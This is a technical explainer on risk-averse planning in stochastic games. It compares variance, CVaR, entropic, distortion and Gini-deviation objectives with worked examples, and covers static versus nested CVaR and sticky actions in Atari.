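# Risk-averse planning in games of chance: how it changes an agent's play and what it costs in average score

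## Games with chance, planners and average score

Risk-averse planning chooses actions in a game, or another task involving chance, by considering both the average score and how much the score can vary or how low it can fall. Most planning programs are risk-neutral, meaning they rank actions by average score alone. The subject overlaps with game-playing search, reinforcement learning (training programs by reward) and the older economic theory of choice under risk.

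Suppose a player can choose between a sure 5 points and a coin flip that gives 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. Both average 5 points, so a risk-neutral planner has no preference, while a risk-averse planner takes the sure 5. It might even take a sure 4, giving up an average of one point per game to avoid the chance of scoring 0. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice between the sure 5 and the coin flip to explain a gap in standard planning programs, which store only each move's mean score and so rate the two moves equally.

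### States, policies and returns

At each step of a game, the player is in a *state*, which is everything about the current position that affects what can happen next. The player picks an *action*, which leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number of points that is often zero. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from one play of the game.

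In a game with chance, one policy produces different returns on different plays. Those returns and their probabilities make up the policy's *return distribution*. The *expected* return is the mean of that distribution, which is the sum of each return multiplied by its probability. For the coin flip, this is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Many programs shrink later rewards before adding them up. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return becomes

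$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and γ = 1 gives back the plain score. The two totals can favour different policies. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note, programs that play Atari video games generally reach higher plain scores when they train on the discounted return, although researchers then judge them on the undiscounted one. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, objects that papers seldom spell out this mismatch. It has practical effects: Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, raised γ from the customary 0.99 to 0.997 because, at a high level of play, the lower value makes a policy look best that does not collect the most points.

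Discounting matters even more once bad outcomes carry a penalty. A loss of 1,000 points that comes 500 steps from now lowers the return by less than 7 points at γ = 0.99, and by about 220 at γ = 0.997. The penalty depends only on this discounted return, so the discount factor limits which disasters a cautious agent will try to avoid.

To choose well, a planner needs the expected return of each action available to it. The usual symbol is Q(s, a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

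$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation covers everything chance might do in between. Programs estimate Q by simulating the game ahead of time, by learning from games they have played, or by some mixture of the two.

### Simulating ahead: Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and produces a next state and reward with the correct probabilities. MCTS tries many continuations from the current position and keeps statistics on them in a tree. A decision node represents a position where the player must choose, and a chance node represents a point where a random event, such as a dice roll, determines what comes next.

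The coin flip translates easily into a dice game. A player holding 5 points may bank them, which ends the game, or roll once more. A roll of 4, 5 or 6 brings the total to 10; a roll of 1, 2 or 3 wipes it out. The top of the tree is a decision node with the actions "bank" and "roll", and beneath "roll" sits a chance node. Each pass of the search then has the four steps that Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games*, list:

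1. Selection. The program walks down the tree from the current position. At a decision node it takes the action with the highest value of $\bar{G}_a + C\sqrt{\ln N / n_a}$, where $\bar{G}_a$ is the action's mean return so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the node. The square root is a bonus for actions with few trials. The theoretical value of C is √2 when returns lie between 0 and 1, though in practice people tune it. At a chance node there is nothing to choose, so the program rolls the die.
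2. Expansion. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
3. Simulation. From there it plays quickly to the end, often with random moves. Many programs substitute a learned estimate of the position's value.
4. Backpropagation. The program carries the result back up the path and updates the visit count and mean return at every node along the way.

The tree grows unevenly because most passes follow promising actions. When time runs out, the program plays the action with the best statistics at the top of the tree. It searches again after the opponent's move or the dice roll.

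Suppose four passes through "roll" returned 10, 0, 10 and 0, and four passes through "bank" returned 5 each time. The search stores "4 visits, mean 5" for both. Because the last step averages the returns, the stored entries no longer show that "roll" twice returned 0. A risk-averse search has to store either more than the visit count and mean, or something else.

Chance nodes also make the search larger. A pair of backgammon dice has 21 distinct rolls, each allowing a different set of moves. Expectiminimax, the classical algorithm for such games, expands every outcome down to a fixed depth and weights each by its exact probability, but the tree grows exponentially. MCTS samples outcomes instead. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave combine the two approaches in a program that follows one sampled outcome per pass but averages the outcomes by their true probabilities on the way back up the tree. *Monte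 Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes a way to cap the number of outcomes at a chance node and raise the cap as visits accumulate. Leaving out an unlikely roll for a while usually does little harm when the planner maximises only the mean, but that roll may matter most when the planner is meant to improve the worst few per cent of plays.

### Learning from play: Q-learning

Q-learning needs no simulator that can restart from any position. The program plays, and after each step it nudges its estimate for the action it took towards what it has just observed:

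$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target. If the current estimate is 4, the action earns 1 point, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 5, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. This is 1.95 above the current estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that gap, to 4.195.

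With a constant α, the same rule keeps changing its estimate for the coin flip. From an estimate of 5, a win moves it to 5.5, and a loss then moves it to 4.95. Over many flips the estimate stays near the mean, and it converges to the mean if α shrinks gradually. The payoffs of 10 and 0 can't be recovered from the final estimate.

A table of estimates works only for small games. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen, replaces the table with a neural network and trains it to reduce the bracketed error in the update. It stores past steps in a buffer and trains on samples from it. To make learning more stable, it computes the target with an older copy of the network. It explores by playing a random action a small fraction of the time. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) extend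 DQN to learn the whole distribution of the return. A risk-averse policy can use this distribution to choose actions, although most earlier distributional programs used only the mean.

### Where chance enters a game

In backgammon and the push-your-luck game Can't Stop, the chance comes from dice. In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, it comes from the new tile that appears in a random empty cell after each move. Antonoglou et al. (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, built a tree search that accounts for chance in such games, and it matched or beat the best earlier programs at 2048 and backgammon.

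Chance can also affect the rewards or the player's control over the game. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) adds several kinds of randomness to Atari games. In one version of Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the ball has a 15% chance of rebounding from a brick without breaking it or scoring. The player cannot change those odds. Another modification makes the game sometimes carry out a move the player did not choose.

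Researchers trained two programs that learn a model of the game, DreamerV3 and STORM, with three training runs per setting. Adding random events to Breakout cut their performance to 15% of the baseline. The learned models also underestimated the variance of the next outcome, by a little over 1 in the standard game and by more than 300 with random events. Three runs is a small sample, but an error that large would mislead any planner that penalises variance, because its forecasts would not show the risk.

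### Atari and sticky actions

Much of the experimental work on risk-averse agents uses the Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 platform that lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games through an emulator. The platform is awkward for studying risk because the original console had no source of random numbers, and in almost every game, repeating the same joystick moves from the same start gives the same result.

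Machado and colleagues showed the consequences with a deliberately crude program, the Brute, which searches for high-scoring sequences of actions and replays the best one it has found. Under an earlier test protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They then introduced *sticky actions*, where the game has a 0.25 probability on every frame of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. They compared average scores with and without this change after 50 million frames.

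| Game | Brute, no added chance | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no added chance | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's score collapsed, while DQN's barely changed. The disturbance is mild. A new action takes effect immediately with probability 0.75 and after exactly k repeats of the old one with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, so the average delay is a third of a frame. Most programs hold each action for four frames, and the old action fills all four in only one of every 256 decisions on average. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 25% was the highest repeat probability at which human testers could not detect any lag.

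Without added chance, an experiment on risk aversion can be uninformative. If the start is fixed, the game is deterministic and the policy always picks the same action in the same state, every play returns the same score. The variance is then zero and the worst score equals the average, so penalising variance or a low worst score cannot change which policy is best. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps, another common practice, helps only a little because everything after the start remains deterministic, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Sticky actions add chance throughout the game. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong jump near the edge costs a life, so the agent has to choose between staying away from the edge for safety and going near it for points.

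Agents encounter apparent randomness even in the deterministic version. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained a program to predict the full distribution of returns in Atari games. The predicted distributions were broad and often close to bell curves. They attribute the apparent randomness to distinct states that look alike on the screen, changes in the agent's policy as it learns, and errors in the network's approximation. In Pong, the exact moment of a reward depends on internal registers that the player cannot see, and the program's forecast split into two peaks. A risk-averse agent in such a game penalises spread that comes partly from its own limited view of the game.

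DQN and many of its successors clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so, as Castro points out, the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. An agent trained this way can be cautious about clipped rewards while its actual score varies widely.

Atari experiments still differ in whether they use sticky actions. The *Environments* page of the Farama Foundation's current documentation offers a recommended version of each game with 25% sticky actions and a popular older version with none. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses sticky actions for all ten of its games, while *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two settings and runs Freeway under both. An Atari result about risk is hard to interpret without knowing which setting was used.

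### Outcome randomness and model uncertainty

*Outcome randomness* (*aleatoric* uncertainty in the technical literature) is chance in the game itself. Even after seeing a million rolls, a backgammon player cannot predict the next one, and the probability of double six is still 1 in 36. *Model uncertainty* (*epistemic* uncertainty) is the agent's ignorance of the game, and it shrinks with experience. An agent new to the modified Breakout does not know how often a hit fails to break a brick. The standard error of its estimate of that 15% rate falls from about 8 percentage points after 20 hits to below 1 point after 2,000, but the outcome of each hit remains just as random.

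*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) points out that a learned estimate of a position's value can be unreliable even when the planner has an exact model of the game, because the estimate depends on which positions the program trained on. Estimates from a search with few simulations are also imprecise. For example, 100 simulations of the coin flip estimate its mean only to within about half a point.

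Dabney and colleagues note that classical approaches to risk deal with the randomness of returns, not uncertainty about their estimated mean. The two call for different behaviour. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) contrasts an optimistic agent, which seeks out unfamiliar parts of the game to learn faster, with a pessimistic one, which steadies its returns by avoiding parts where outcomes vary. An agent can sensibly do both. But if it adds the two kinds of uncertainty together and penalises the total, it will avoid unfamiliar moves as well as dangerous ones, and may never learn that some of the unfamiliar ones are safe.

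## Choosing what to penalise

To rank its actions, a planner has to turn each action's return distribution into a single number, such as the expected return. Risk-averse planners use other numbers, which depend on different parts of the distribution, so two cautious planners can make opposite choices in the same position.

One gamble is enough to compare them. Trinh and colleagues tested planners on a small game called Two-Level Risky Treasure. The player takes a safe 2 points or goes after a treasure, which pays 500 points with probability 0.4 and costs 10 points otherwise. In the full game a noisy hint comes first, and the player can still back out for −1 point. Without the hint, the choice is between a sure 2 and a gamble with mean

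$$0.4 \times 500 + 0.6 \times (-10) = 194$$

and a standard deviation of about 250. Taking the sure 2 therefore gives up 192 points on average. This loss of expected score is the *price of risk aversion*. Each measure below has a setting that controls caution, and at some value of it the gamble is worth exactly 2 and the planner switches. The arithmetic on this simplified gamble is original here and does not come from Trinh and colleagues' paper.

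### Penalising spread

The oldest approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[(G - \mathbb{E}[G])^2\big].$$

Here λ sets how cautious the planner is. The treasure is 306 points above the mean and the failure is 204 points below it, so the variance is 0.4 × 306² + 0.6 × 204² = 62,424. The planner switches to the guaranteed 2 points at λ = 192 / 62,424, or about 0.0031.

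Variance depends on every outcome, but it treats outcomes above the mean the same as those below it. In the treasure gamble, 60% of the variance comes from winning. Variance also squares each outcome's distance from the mean, so one extreme outcome can outweigh many moderate ones.

A similar objective subtracts k standard deviations from the mean, E[G] − k·SD[G]. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in points and k has no units. The switch comes at k = 192 / 249.8, or about 0.77. This objective still penalises scores above the mean as much as scores equally far below it.

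### Averaging the worst plays

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average return over the worst fraction τ of plays:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

The *quantile function* F⁻¹(u) gives the return found a fraction u of the way up when all plays are ordered from worst to best. To compute CVaR for a short list of outcomes, one adds up probabilities from the worst outcome upward until they reach τ, counting only as much of the last outcome's probability as is needed. For the treasure gamble at τ = 0.7, this means counting −10 with probability 0.6 and 500 with probability 0.1, which gives (−6 + 50) / 0.7, or about 63.

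For any τ up to 0.6, CVaR is −10 because the worst plays are all failures. Above 0.6 it is 500 − 306/τ, which climbs steeply from −10 at τ = 0.60 to 2 at about 0.61, 29 at 0.65 and 194 at 1. A planner therefore switches at τ of about 0.61. CVaR depends only on how bad the plays below the cut-off are.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk keeps every outcome but weights bad ones exponentially. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define it for costs, which a planner minimises. With the sign reversed for scores, it becomes

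$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta G}\big].$$

This value approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the worst outcome as β grows. The treasure gamble is worth about 164 at β = 0.001, 41 at β = 0.01 and −5 at β = 0.1. The agent switches to the guaranteed 2 at about β = 0.043.

For small β, the formula is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 0.001, this approximation gives 163, compared with 164 from the formula itself. The difference grows as caution rises. Where the variance penalty lowers the gamble's value to 2, the entropic measure with the matching β still values it at about 68, because the exponential reduces the influence of large wins, while the variance penalty counts them against the gamble.

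The size of a large win eventually has little effect on an entropic planner's choices too. At β = 0.043, the factor e^(−500β) is below one in a billion, so the planner treats the treasure as much better than failure, but its exact value hardly matters. Cutting the prize from 500 to 100 moves the switching point only from 0.0426 to 0.0420.

Santos and colleagues call entropic risk the only risk measure that planners can break down stage by stage with dynamic programming, which explains much of its appeal for search. But it may need a very large number of simulations. In the repeated-choice problem on which they build their planner, the bound on the error after n trials is proportional to e^(2βR)/√n, where R is the largest possible cost or gain on one trial. With R = 500 and β = 0.043, the exponential factor exceeds 10¹⁸. The true error may be far smaller, but with these values the worst-case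 bound gives no practical assurance.

### Reweighting the quantiles

The ordinary mean gives every quantile the same weight. A *distortion risk measure* first bends the scale from worst to best with a function D, and then averages:

$$\int_0^1 F^{-1}\big(D(u)\big)\,du.$$

If D(u) lies below u, the average draws more on bad plays. CVaR is the case D(u) = τu. Dabney and colleagues tried several others in their Atari agent. The Wang measure, from insurance pricing, uses

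$$D(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve and a negative η makes the planner cautious. Their power measure, for negative η, uses

$$D(u) = 1 - (1-u)^{1/(1+|\eta|)}.$$

When 1 + |η| is a whole number n, the power measure equals the expected worst result of n independent plays. In the treasure gamble, the worst of four plays averages about 3 points and the worst of five about −5, so an agent using this measure switches from the gamble to the sure 2 points when 1 + |η| is between 4 and 5, at η of about −3.09. With the Wang measure, the agent switches at η of about −1.73.

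CVaR, Wang and power all switch when the weight on the treasure has fallen from 40% to 2.4%, since 0.024 × 500 − 0.976 × 10 is about 2. However, CVaR gives zero weight to everything above its cut-off, while the Wang and power measures give even the best outcomes a small positive weight.

Dabney and colleagues also used a curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gambles, and set its parameter to the value that best matched human subjects. The curve reduces the influence of both tails, so an agent using it is not consistently risk-averse. Under this curve, the treasure gamble is worth a little over 140.

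Entropic risk comes from expected utility, which changes how much each outcome is worth, whereas distortion measures change its probability. The two approaches can lead to different choices, although Dabney and colleagues call them fundamentally equivalent. Expected utility obeys the *independence* rule, which says that if a player prefers A to B, mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome does not reverse the preference. CVaR can break this rule. At τ = 0.5, a CVaR planner prefers the sure 2 to the treasure gamble, which it rates at −10. Now suppose a coin flip first decides whether the player receives 1,000 points outright or faces the treasure choice, and the planner must commit beforehand. The worst half of all plays now consists of exactly those in which the flip does not award the 1,000 points. Their average is 194 with the gamble and 2 with the safe option, so the same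 planner commits to the gamble. An entropic planner makes the same choice before and after the coin flip.

### A refused gift and an invisible prize

Suppose a player is offered a free 1% chance of 100 points. The worst outcome of accepting is a score of zero, which is also the result of declining. The offer has a mean of 1 and a variance of 99. With λ = 0.02, the variance penalty values it at 1 − 0.02 × 99 = −0.98, so the planner declines.

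The same fault appears in the treasure gamble. At λ = 0.005, a planner values the gamble at about −118 and refuses it. Cutting the prize from 500 to 100 reduces the variance so much that the value rises to about 19, so the planner accepts a worse version of the gamble it refused. At λ = 0.02, it values the original gamble at about −1,050, although the most it can lose is 10 points.

With a penalty on the standard deviation, the planner still refuses the free ticket for any k above about 0.10. A larger prize does not change this, because the mean and standard deviation grow in proportion.

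*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the axioms that explain this fault. A *coherent risk measure* must be monotone, meaning that an option that does at least as well as another in every case cannot receive a worse rating. Adding a sure 10 points to every outcome must also improve the rating by 10. A *measure of variability*, such as variance, must ignore the added 10 points and equal zero for any fixed score. It need not be monotone, and most of the practical ones are not. Subtracting a measure of variability from the mean therefore doesn't guarantee that a free prize is rated at zero or above. CVaR, entropic risk and the distortion measures above are monotone at every setting, so planners that use them never rate the free ticket below zero.

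CVaR has the opposite problem. At any τ up to 0.6, it gives the treasure gamble a value of −10, and it would give the same value if the treasure were worth 5 points instead of 500, even though the gamble's mean would then be only −4. If a planner had to choose between the two versions, they would tie under CVaR, and an arbitrary tie-break could lower the average score by 198 points without improving the worst plays. CVaR also gives the free ticket a value of zero for every τ up to 0.99.

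Researchers use tail levels in this range. Trinh and colleagues searched over levels from 0.05 to 0.25 and used 0.25 for the treasure game, where their CVaR planners settled on the safe option. At that level, the planners would have made the same choice whether the prize was 500 or 5 million. A player who wants protection from disaster, but also wants to collect large prizes when the downside is equal, needs a measure that gives some weight to the best outcomes.

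### Replacing the variance

*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) raises two further objections to variance. The first is that the best policy can depend on the units of the score, because multiplying every reward by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c². If the treasure game counted in hundreds of points, the choice would be between a sure 0.02 and a gamble on 5 or −0.1. A planner with λ = 0.02, which refused the original gamble, would now accept it. Programmers often rescale rewards to steady the training of a neural network, and with a variance penalty this can change which policy is best.

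The second objection is that a variance penalty makes learning harder. Many risk-averse agents learn by *policy gradient*, which means they play a batch of games, estimate how small changes to the policy would alter the objective, and adjust the policy accordingly. With a variance penalty, the estimate contains the square of each return. A game worth 500 points enters as 250,000, and a few such games can swing the update. The estimate also contains the product of the mean return and its gradient, and the agent needs two separate batches of games to estimate that product without bias. Even with perfect estimates, finding the best policy for a mean-variance objective is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

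Some researchers penalise the variance of the individual rewards instead. This works poorly when a game has one large reward at the end. In the 2023 paper's maze, the agent loses 1 point per step and the safe route always gives the same total, so its return has no variance. But the individual rewards along that route have a variance of 10 when the goal is worth 10 points, and about 36 when it is worth 20. One version of the method subtracts λ times the squared reward at each step. At λ = 0.1, it subtracts 40 points for reaching a goal worth 20, so the agent may learn to avoid the goal.

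As a replacement, Luo and colleagues proposed the *Gini deviation*, half the average gap between two independent plays:

$$\mathrm{GD}[G] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|G - G^*| = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,(2u-1)\,du.$$

G* is the return of the second play. Squaring the gap between the two returns, instead of taking its absolute value, would give the variance. In the treasure gamble, two plays have different returns with probability 0.48, and the difference is then 510 points, so the Gini deviation is 0.48 × 510 / 2 = 122.4. Multiplying all rewards by c also multiplies the Gini deviation by c, so the unit of scoring no longer affects the best policy.

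Penalising Gini deviation also makes the free-prize problem easier to control. The objective E[G] − λ·GD[G] gives the quantile at u a weight of 1 − λ(2u − 1), which falls from 1 + λ for the worst play to 1 − λ for the best. As long as λ is at most 1, no weight is negative and the planner never refuses a free prize. At λ = 1 the objective equals the expected value of the worse of two plays, which is the power measure with η = −1. In the treasure gamble, however, the planner switches to the sure 2 only when λ reaches about 1.57. This is above 1, so a Gini planner cautious enough to take the sure 2 would also turn down the free ticket.

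The standard deviation is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but both papers state this bound for the variance. A coin flip between 0 and 0.1 is a counterexample to their version, because its variance is 0.0025 and its Gini deviation is 0.025.

In the maze, the shortest route crosses a square that gives −15, −1 or 13 points with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A longer, safe route avoids that square. The ordinary mean-variance agent learned the safe route well when the goal was worth 20 points. When the researchers raised the goal to 40, which changes neither route's variance, that agent and two related ones did worse, and a per-step variance agent stopped finding the safe route. The Gini agent learned the safe route with either goal value. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the researchers added noise to the reward for landing on the right. Only the Gini agent both landed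 reliably and favoured the left, and its return was close to that of a risk-neutral agent.

#### Nine measures compared

In 2025 Luo and colleagues widened the comparison to nine measures of variability. Besides variance, standard deviation and Gini deviation, they tested:

- Mean deviation, the average distance from the mean.
- Mean-median deviation, the average distance from the median.
- Inter-quantile range, the gap between a high quantile and the matching low one.
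- Semi-variance, which counts squared distances only for returns below the mean, and its square root, the semi-standard deviation.
- CVaR deviation, the mean minus the CVaR.

Each agent maximised the mean return minus a multiple of one measure. The researchers did ten training runs per setting in a maze with four kinds of random reward, in LunarLander and in two simulated robot tasks.

Variance and semi-variance did badly throughout. Their updates were unstable and often produced neither a cautious policy nor a good risk-neutral one. Taking their square roots helped, though standard deviation still did poorly when the maze's random reward was far from a bell curve. With the inter-quantile range, the agent learned slowly when the rare extreme rewards fell outside the two quantiles. CVaR deviation and Gini deviation were the most consistent. In LunarLander, CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean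 deviation and semi-standard deviation each led to safe landings more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for standard deviation and mean-median deviation.

These results are better evidence about which measures are easy to learn with than about which preferences are sensible. In LunarLander and the robot tasks, the risky region adds noise with a mean of zero, so an agent gives up little by avoiding it. No test offered a large prize with a small downside, where the measures disagree most. The instability also arises from policy gradients. A planner that can calculate a small game's return distribution exactly doesn't have to estimate squared returns. The remaining objections to penalising variance are that the penalty depends on the unit of scoring and that it can make the planner refuse a gift.

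CVaR deviation has an advantage that these tests could not bring out. Subtracting λ times the CVaR deviation from the mean gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G),$$

a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR. With τ = 0.05, a planner using it switches to the sure 2 at λ of about 0.94. Below λ = 1 it always accepts the free ticket, and it always prefers a treasure of 500 to one of 5. This blend therefore avoids both failures and can still be cautious enough to take the sure 2.

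### Matching the measure to the game

A setting that suits one gamble can be nearly useless in another. Suppose each planner has the setting that makes it indifferent in the treasure choice. It then faces a 1% chance of losing 100 points in one case and 500 in another. The table shows the most points each planner would give up to remove the risk.

| Objective and setting | To remove a 1% chance of losing 100 | To remove a 1% chance of losing 500 |
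|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 1 | 5 |
| Mean − λ × variance, λ = 0.0031 | 1.3 | 13 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.61 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Mean − λ × Gini deviation, λ = 1.57 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Power, η = −3.09 | 4 | 20 |
| Mean − k × standard deviation, k = 0.77 | 8.6 | 43 |
| Entropic, β = 0.043 | 12 | 392 |
| Mean and CVaR combined, τ = 0.05, λ = 0.94 | 19 | 94 |
| Wang, η = −1.73 | 28 | 138 |

All of these planners are equally cautious about a 60% chance of losing 10 points, but the number of points they would give up to avoid the larger risk ranges from 8 to 392. In a game with rare disasters, such as a wrong jump that ends the play, CVaR needs a τ close to the disaster's probability. The Wang measure puts heavy weight on rare bad outcomes without such close tuning. Entropic risk suits games where a disaster five times as large should be treated as far more than five times as bad. This extra penalty for larger disasters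 serves no purpose when all disasters are equally final.

For games that depend on occasional jackpots, the combination of mean and CVaR is a better choice. Variance penalises the jackpot, and CVaR with a small τ is the same whether the jackpot is large or small. The combination keeps a fixed share of its weight on the average, so a larger jackpot always counts for more.

Scores differ greatly in size across Atari games, so the same λ or β produces a different degree of risk aversion in different games. CVaR, the Wang and power measures, the Gini deviation and the standard deviation avoid this problem because they scale in proportion to the score. None of them can recover the differences in reward size that DQN removes by clipping rewards. Clipping turns the treasure choice into a sure 1 against a gamble on 1 or −1, so even a risk-neutral agent takes the safe option.

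If the randomness is roughly symmetric and the options have similar means, most of these measures rank the options the same way, so the choice of measure can depend on which is easiest to estimate. CVaR at τ = 0.05 uses only 5 of every 100 simulated plays, while the Gini deviation uses all 100.

The number of separate gambles in a game also matters. Suppose the player must choose between the total of ten independent treasure gambles and ten sure 2s. Variance and entropic risk add up across independent gambles, so their switching points stay at 0.0031 and 0.043. The switching point for the standard deviation rises from 0.77 to about 2.4, because good and bad luck partly cancel. CVaR changes even more. At τ = 0.25, a single gamble is worth −10 against a sure 2, while the total of ten is worth about 980 against a sure 20.

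## Applying the penalty to whole games or to single steps

A planner can apply a risk measure once, to the return of the whole game (*static* risk), or at every step, to the immediate reward plus the value of the next position (*nested* risk, which some papers call "dynamic" or "iterated"). The choice can reverse a decision under CVaR, but it makes no difference under the ordinary mean, because averaging step by step gives the overall average.

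### A two-round game

Suppose each of two rounds pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. The total is 2 with probability 0.81, 0 with probability 0.18 and −2 with probability 0.01, so the mean is 1.6. At τ = 0.1, static CVaR averages the worst tenth of plays, which consists of the 1% that end on −2 and another 9% that end on 0:

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-2) + 0.09 \times 0}{0.1} = -0.2.$$

Nested CVaR works backwards from the end. Trinh and colleagues, whose planners aim for it, define it by

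$$Q(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose γ = 1. Round two has a 10% chance of −1, which makes up the entire worst tenth of outcomes, so round two is worth −1. Round one therefore leads to 1 − 1 = 0 with probability 0.9 and to −1 − 1 = −2 with probability 0.1. Its worst tenth is all −2, so the whole game is worth −2.

A nested planner would therefore choose a guaranteed score of −1 over playing, but a static planner would not. The nested planner gives up 2.6 points on average to avoid a score that comes up once in 100 plays.

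The gap grows with the length of the game. Over ten such rounds the mean is 8 and the static CVaR is about 4.3, but the nested CVaR is −10, a score with a probability of one in ten billion. Nested CVaR over T steps is never below static CVaR at τ to the power T, but it can be above static CVaR at τ. For example, suppose a coin flip leads either to a sure −50 or to a gamble that pays −100 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the nested value is −50 and the static value is −60. In the two-round game, the static value is −0.2 at τ = 0.1, but the planner needs τ of about 0.18 to get the same nested value. Two papers that both report "CVaR at 0.1" can therefore describe agents with very different degrees of caution.

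### When the best move depends on the score

Static CVaR has a difficulty of its own. Change the game so that the player may decline round two, and so that losing round two costs 4 points instead of 1. Round two now has a mean of 0.5. The player has four possible plans:

| Plan for round two | Mean score | Static CVaR, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.3 | −3.2 |
| Play only after a win | 1.25 | −2.8 |
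| Play only after a loss | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Never play | 0.8 | −1 |

The static planner's best plan is to play round two after a loss and decline it after a win. A player who lost round one is already in the worst tenth of plays. Only the average within that tenth counts, and playing round two raises it. After a win, playing round two could end in −3, which would add new plays to the worst tenth.

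The player faces the same offer in both cases but has a different score. A policy that ignores the score cannot follow this plan. The best such policy never plays, which gives a CVaR of −1. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), a paper on route planning for planetary vehicles, likewise explains that CVaR policies generally depend on history because CVaR depends on the accumulated cost.

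The plan is also not *time-consistent*, meaning that a player who reconsiders it midway may no longer want to follow it. Suppose the player loses round one and then applies CVaR at τ = 0.1 to what remains. Declining is worth 0 and playing is worth −4, so the player declines. An agent that replans like this never plays round two. Replanning lowers its CVaR over whole games from −0.5 to −1 and its mean from 0.85 to 0.8. Tree search can have this problem because it normally replans from the current position at every move.

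Nested CVaR is time-consistent because each step's value uses the comparisons the planner will make at later steps. But it still incurs the loss, because the nested planner also never plays round two. The right target depends on what the user wants. The static plan gambles when behind, which is odd for a cautious agent, and it produces a −5 in one play out of 100. Someone who cannot accept a −5 might prefer the nested plan or a smaller τ. Static CVaR is the natural target for someone who judges an agent by its final scores over many games.

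### Adding the score to the state

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that static CVaR reduces to an ordinary planning problem once the state includes a running total of past rewards. (Average value at risk is another name for CVaR.) Later work calls this total the *stock*. The reduction starts from a second formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

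Here b is a target score, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. Once b is fixed, the planner only has to minimise an ordinary average. The final shortfall depends on the stock plus the rewards still to come, so the planner needs no history beyond the current position and the stock. It can work backwards one step at a time, as a risk-neutral planner does. It then repeats the calculation for other values of b and keeps the best.

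In the game above with b = 0, the stock is 1 after a win. Declining then leaves no shortfall, while playing ends on −3 with probability 0.1, which is an average shortfall of 0.3. The planner therefore declines. After a loss the stock is −1. Declining then leaves a certain shortfall of 1, while playing reaches 0 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, which is an average shortfall of 0.5. The planner therefore plays. The average shortfall over the whole game is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The formula gives 0 − 0.05/0.1 = −0.5, as in the table, and no other target gives a higher value.

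This also removes the inconsistency. If the agent carries b and the stock forward and keeps minimising the shortfall below b, then after a loss it still makes the choice it planned at the start.

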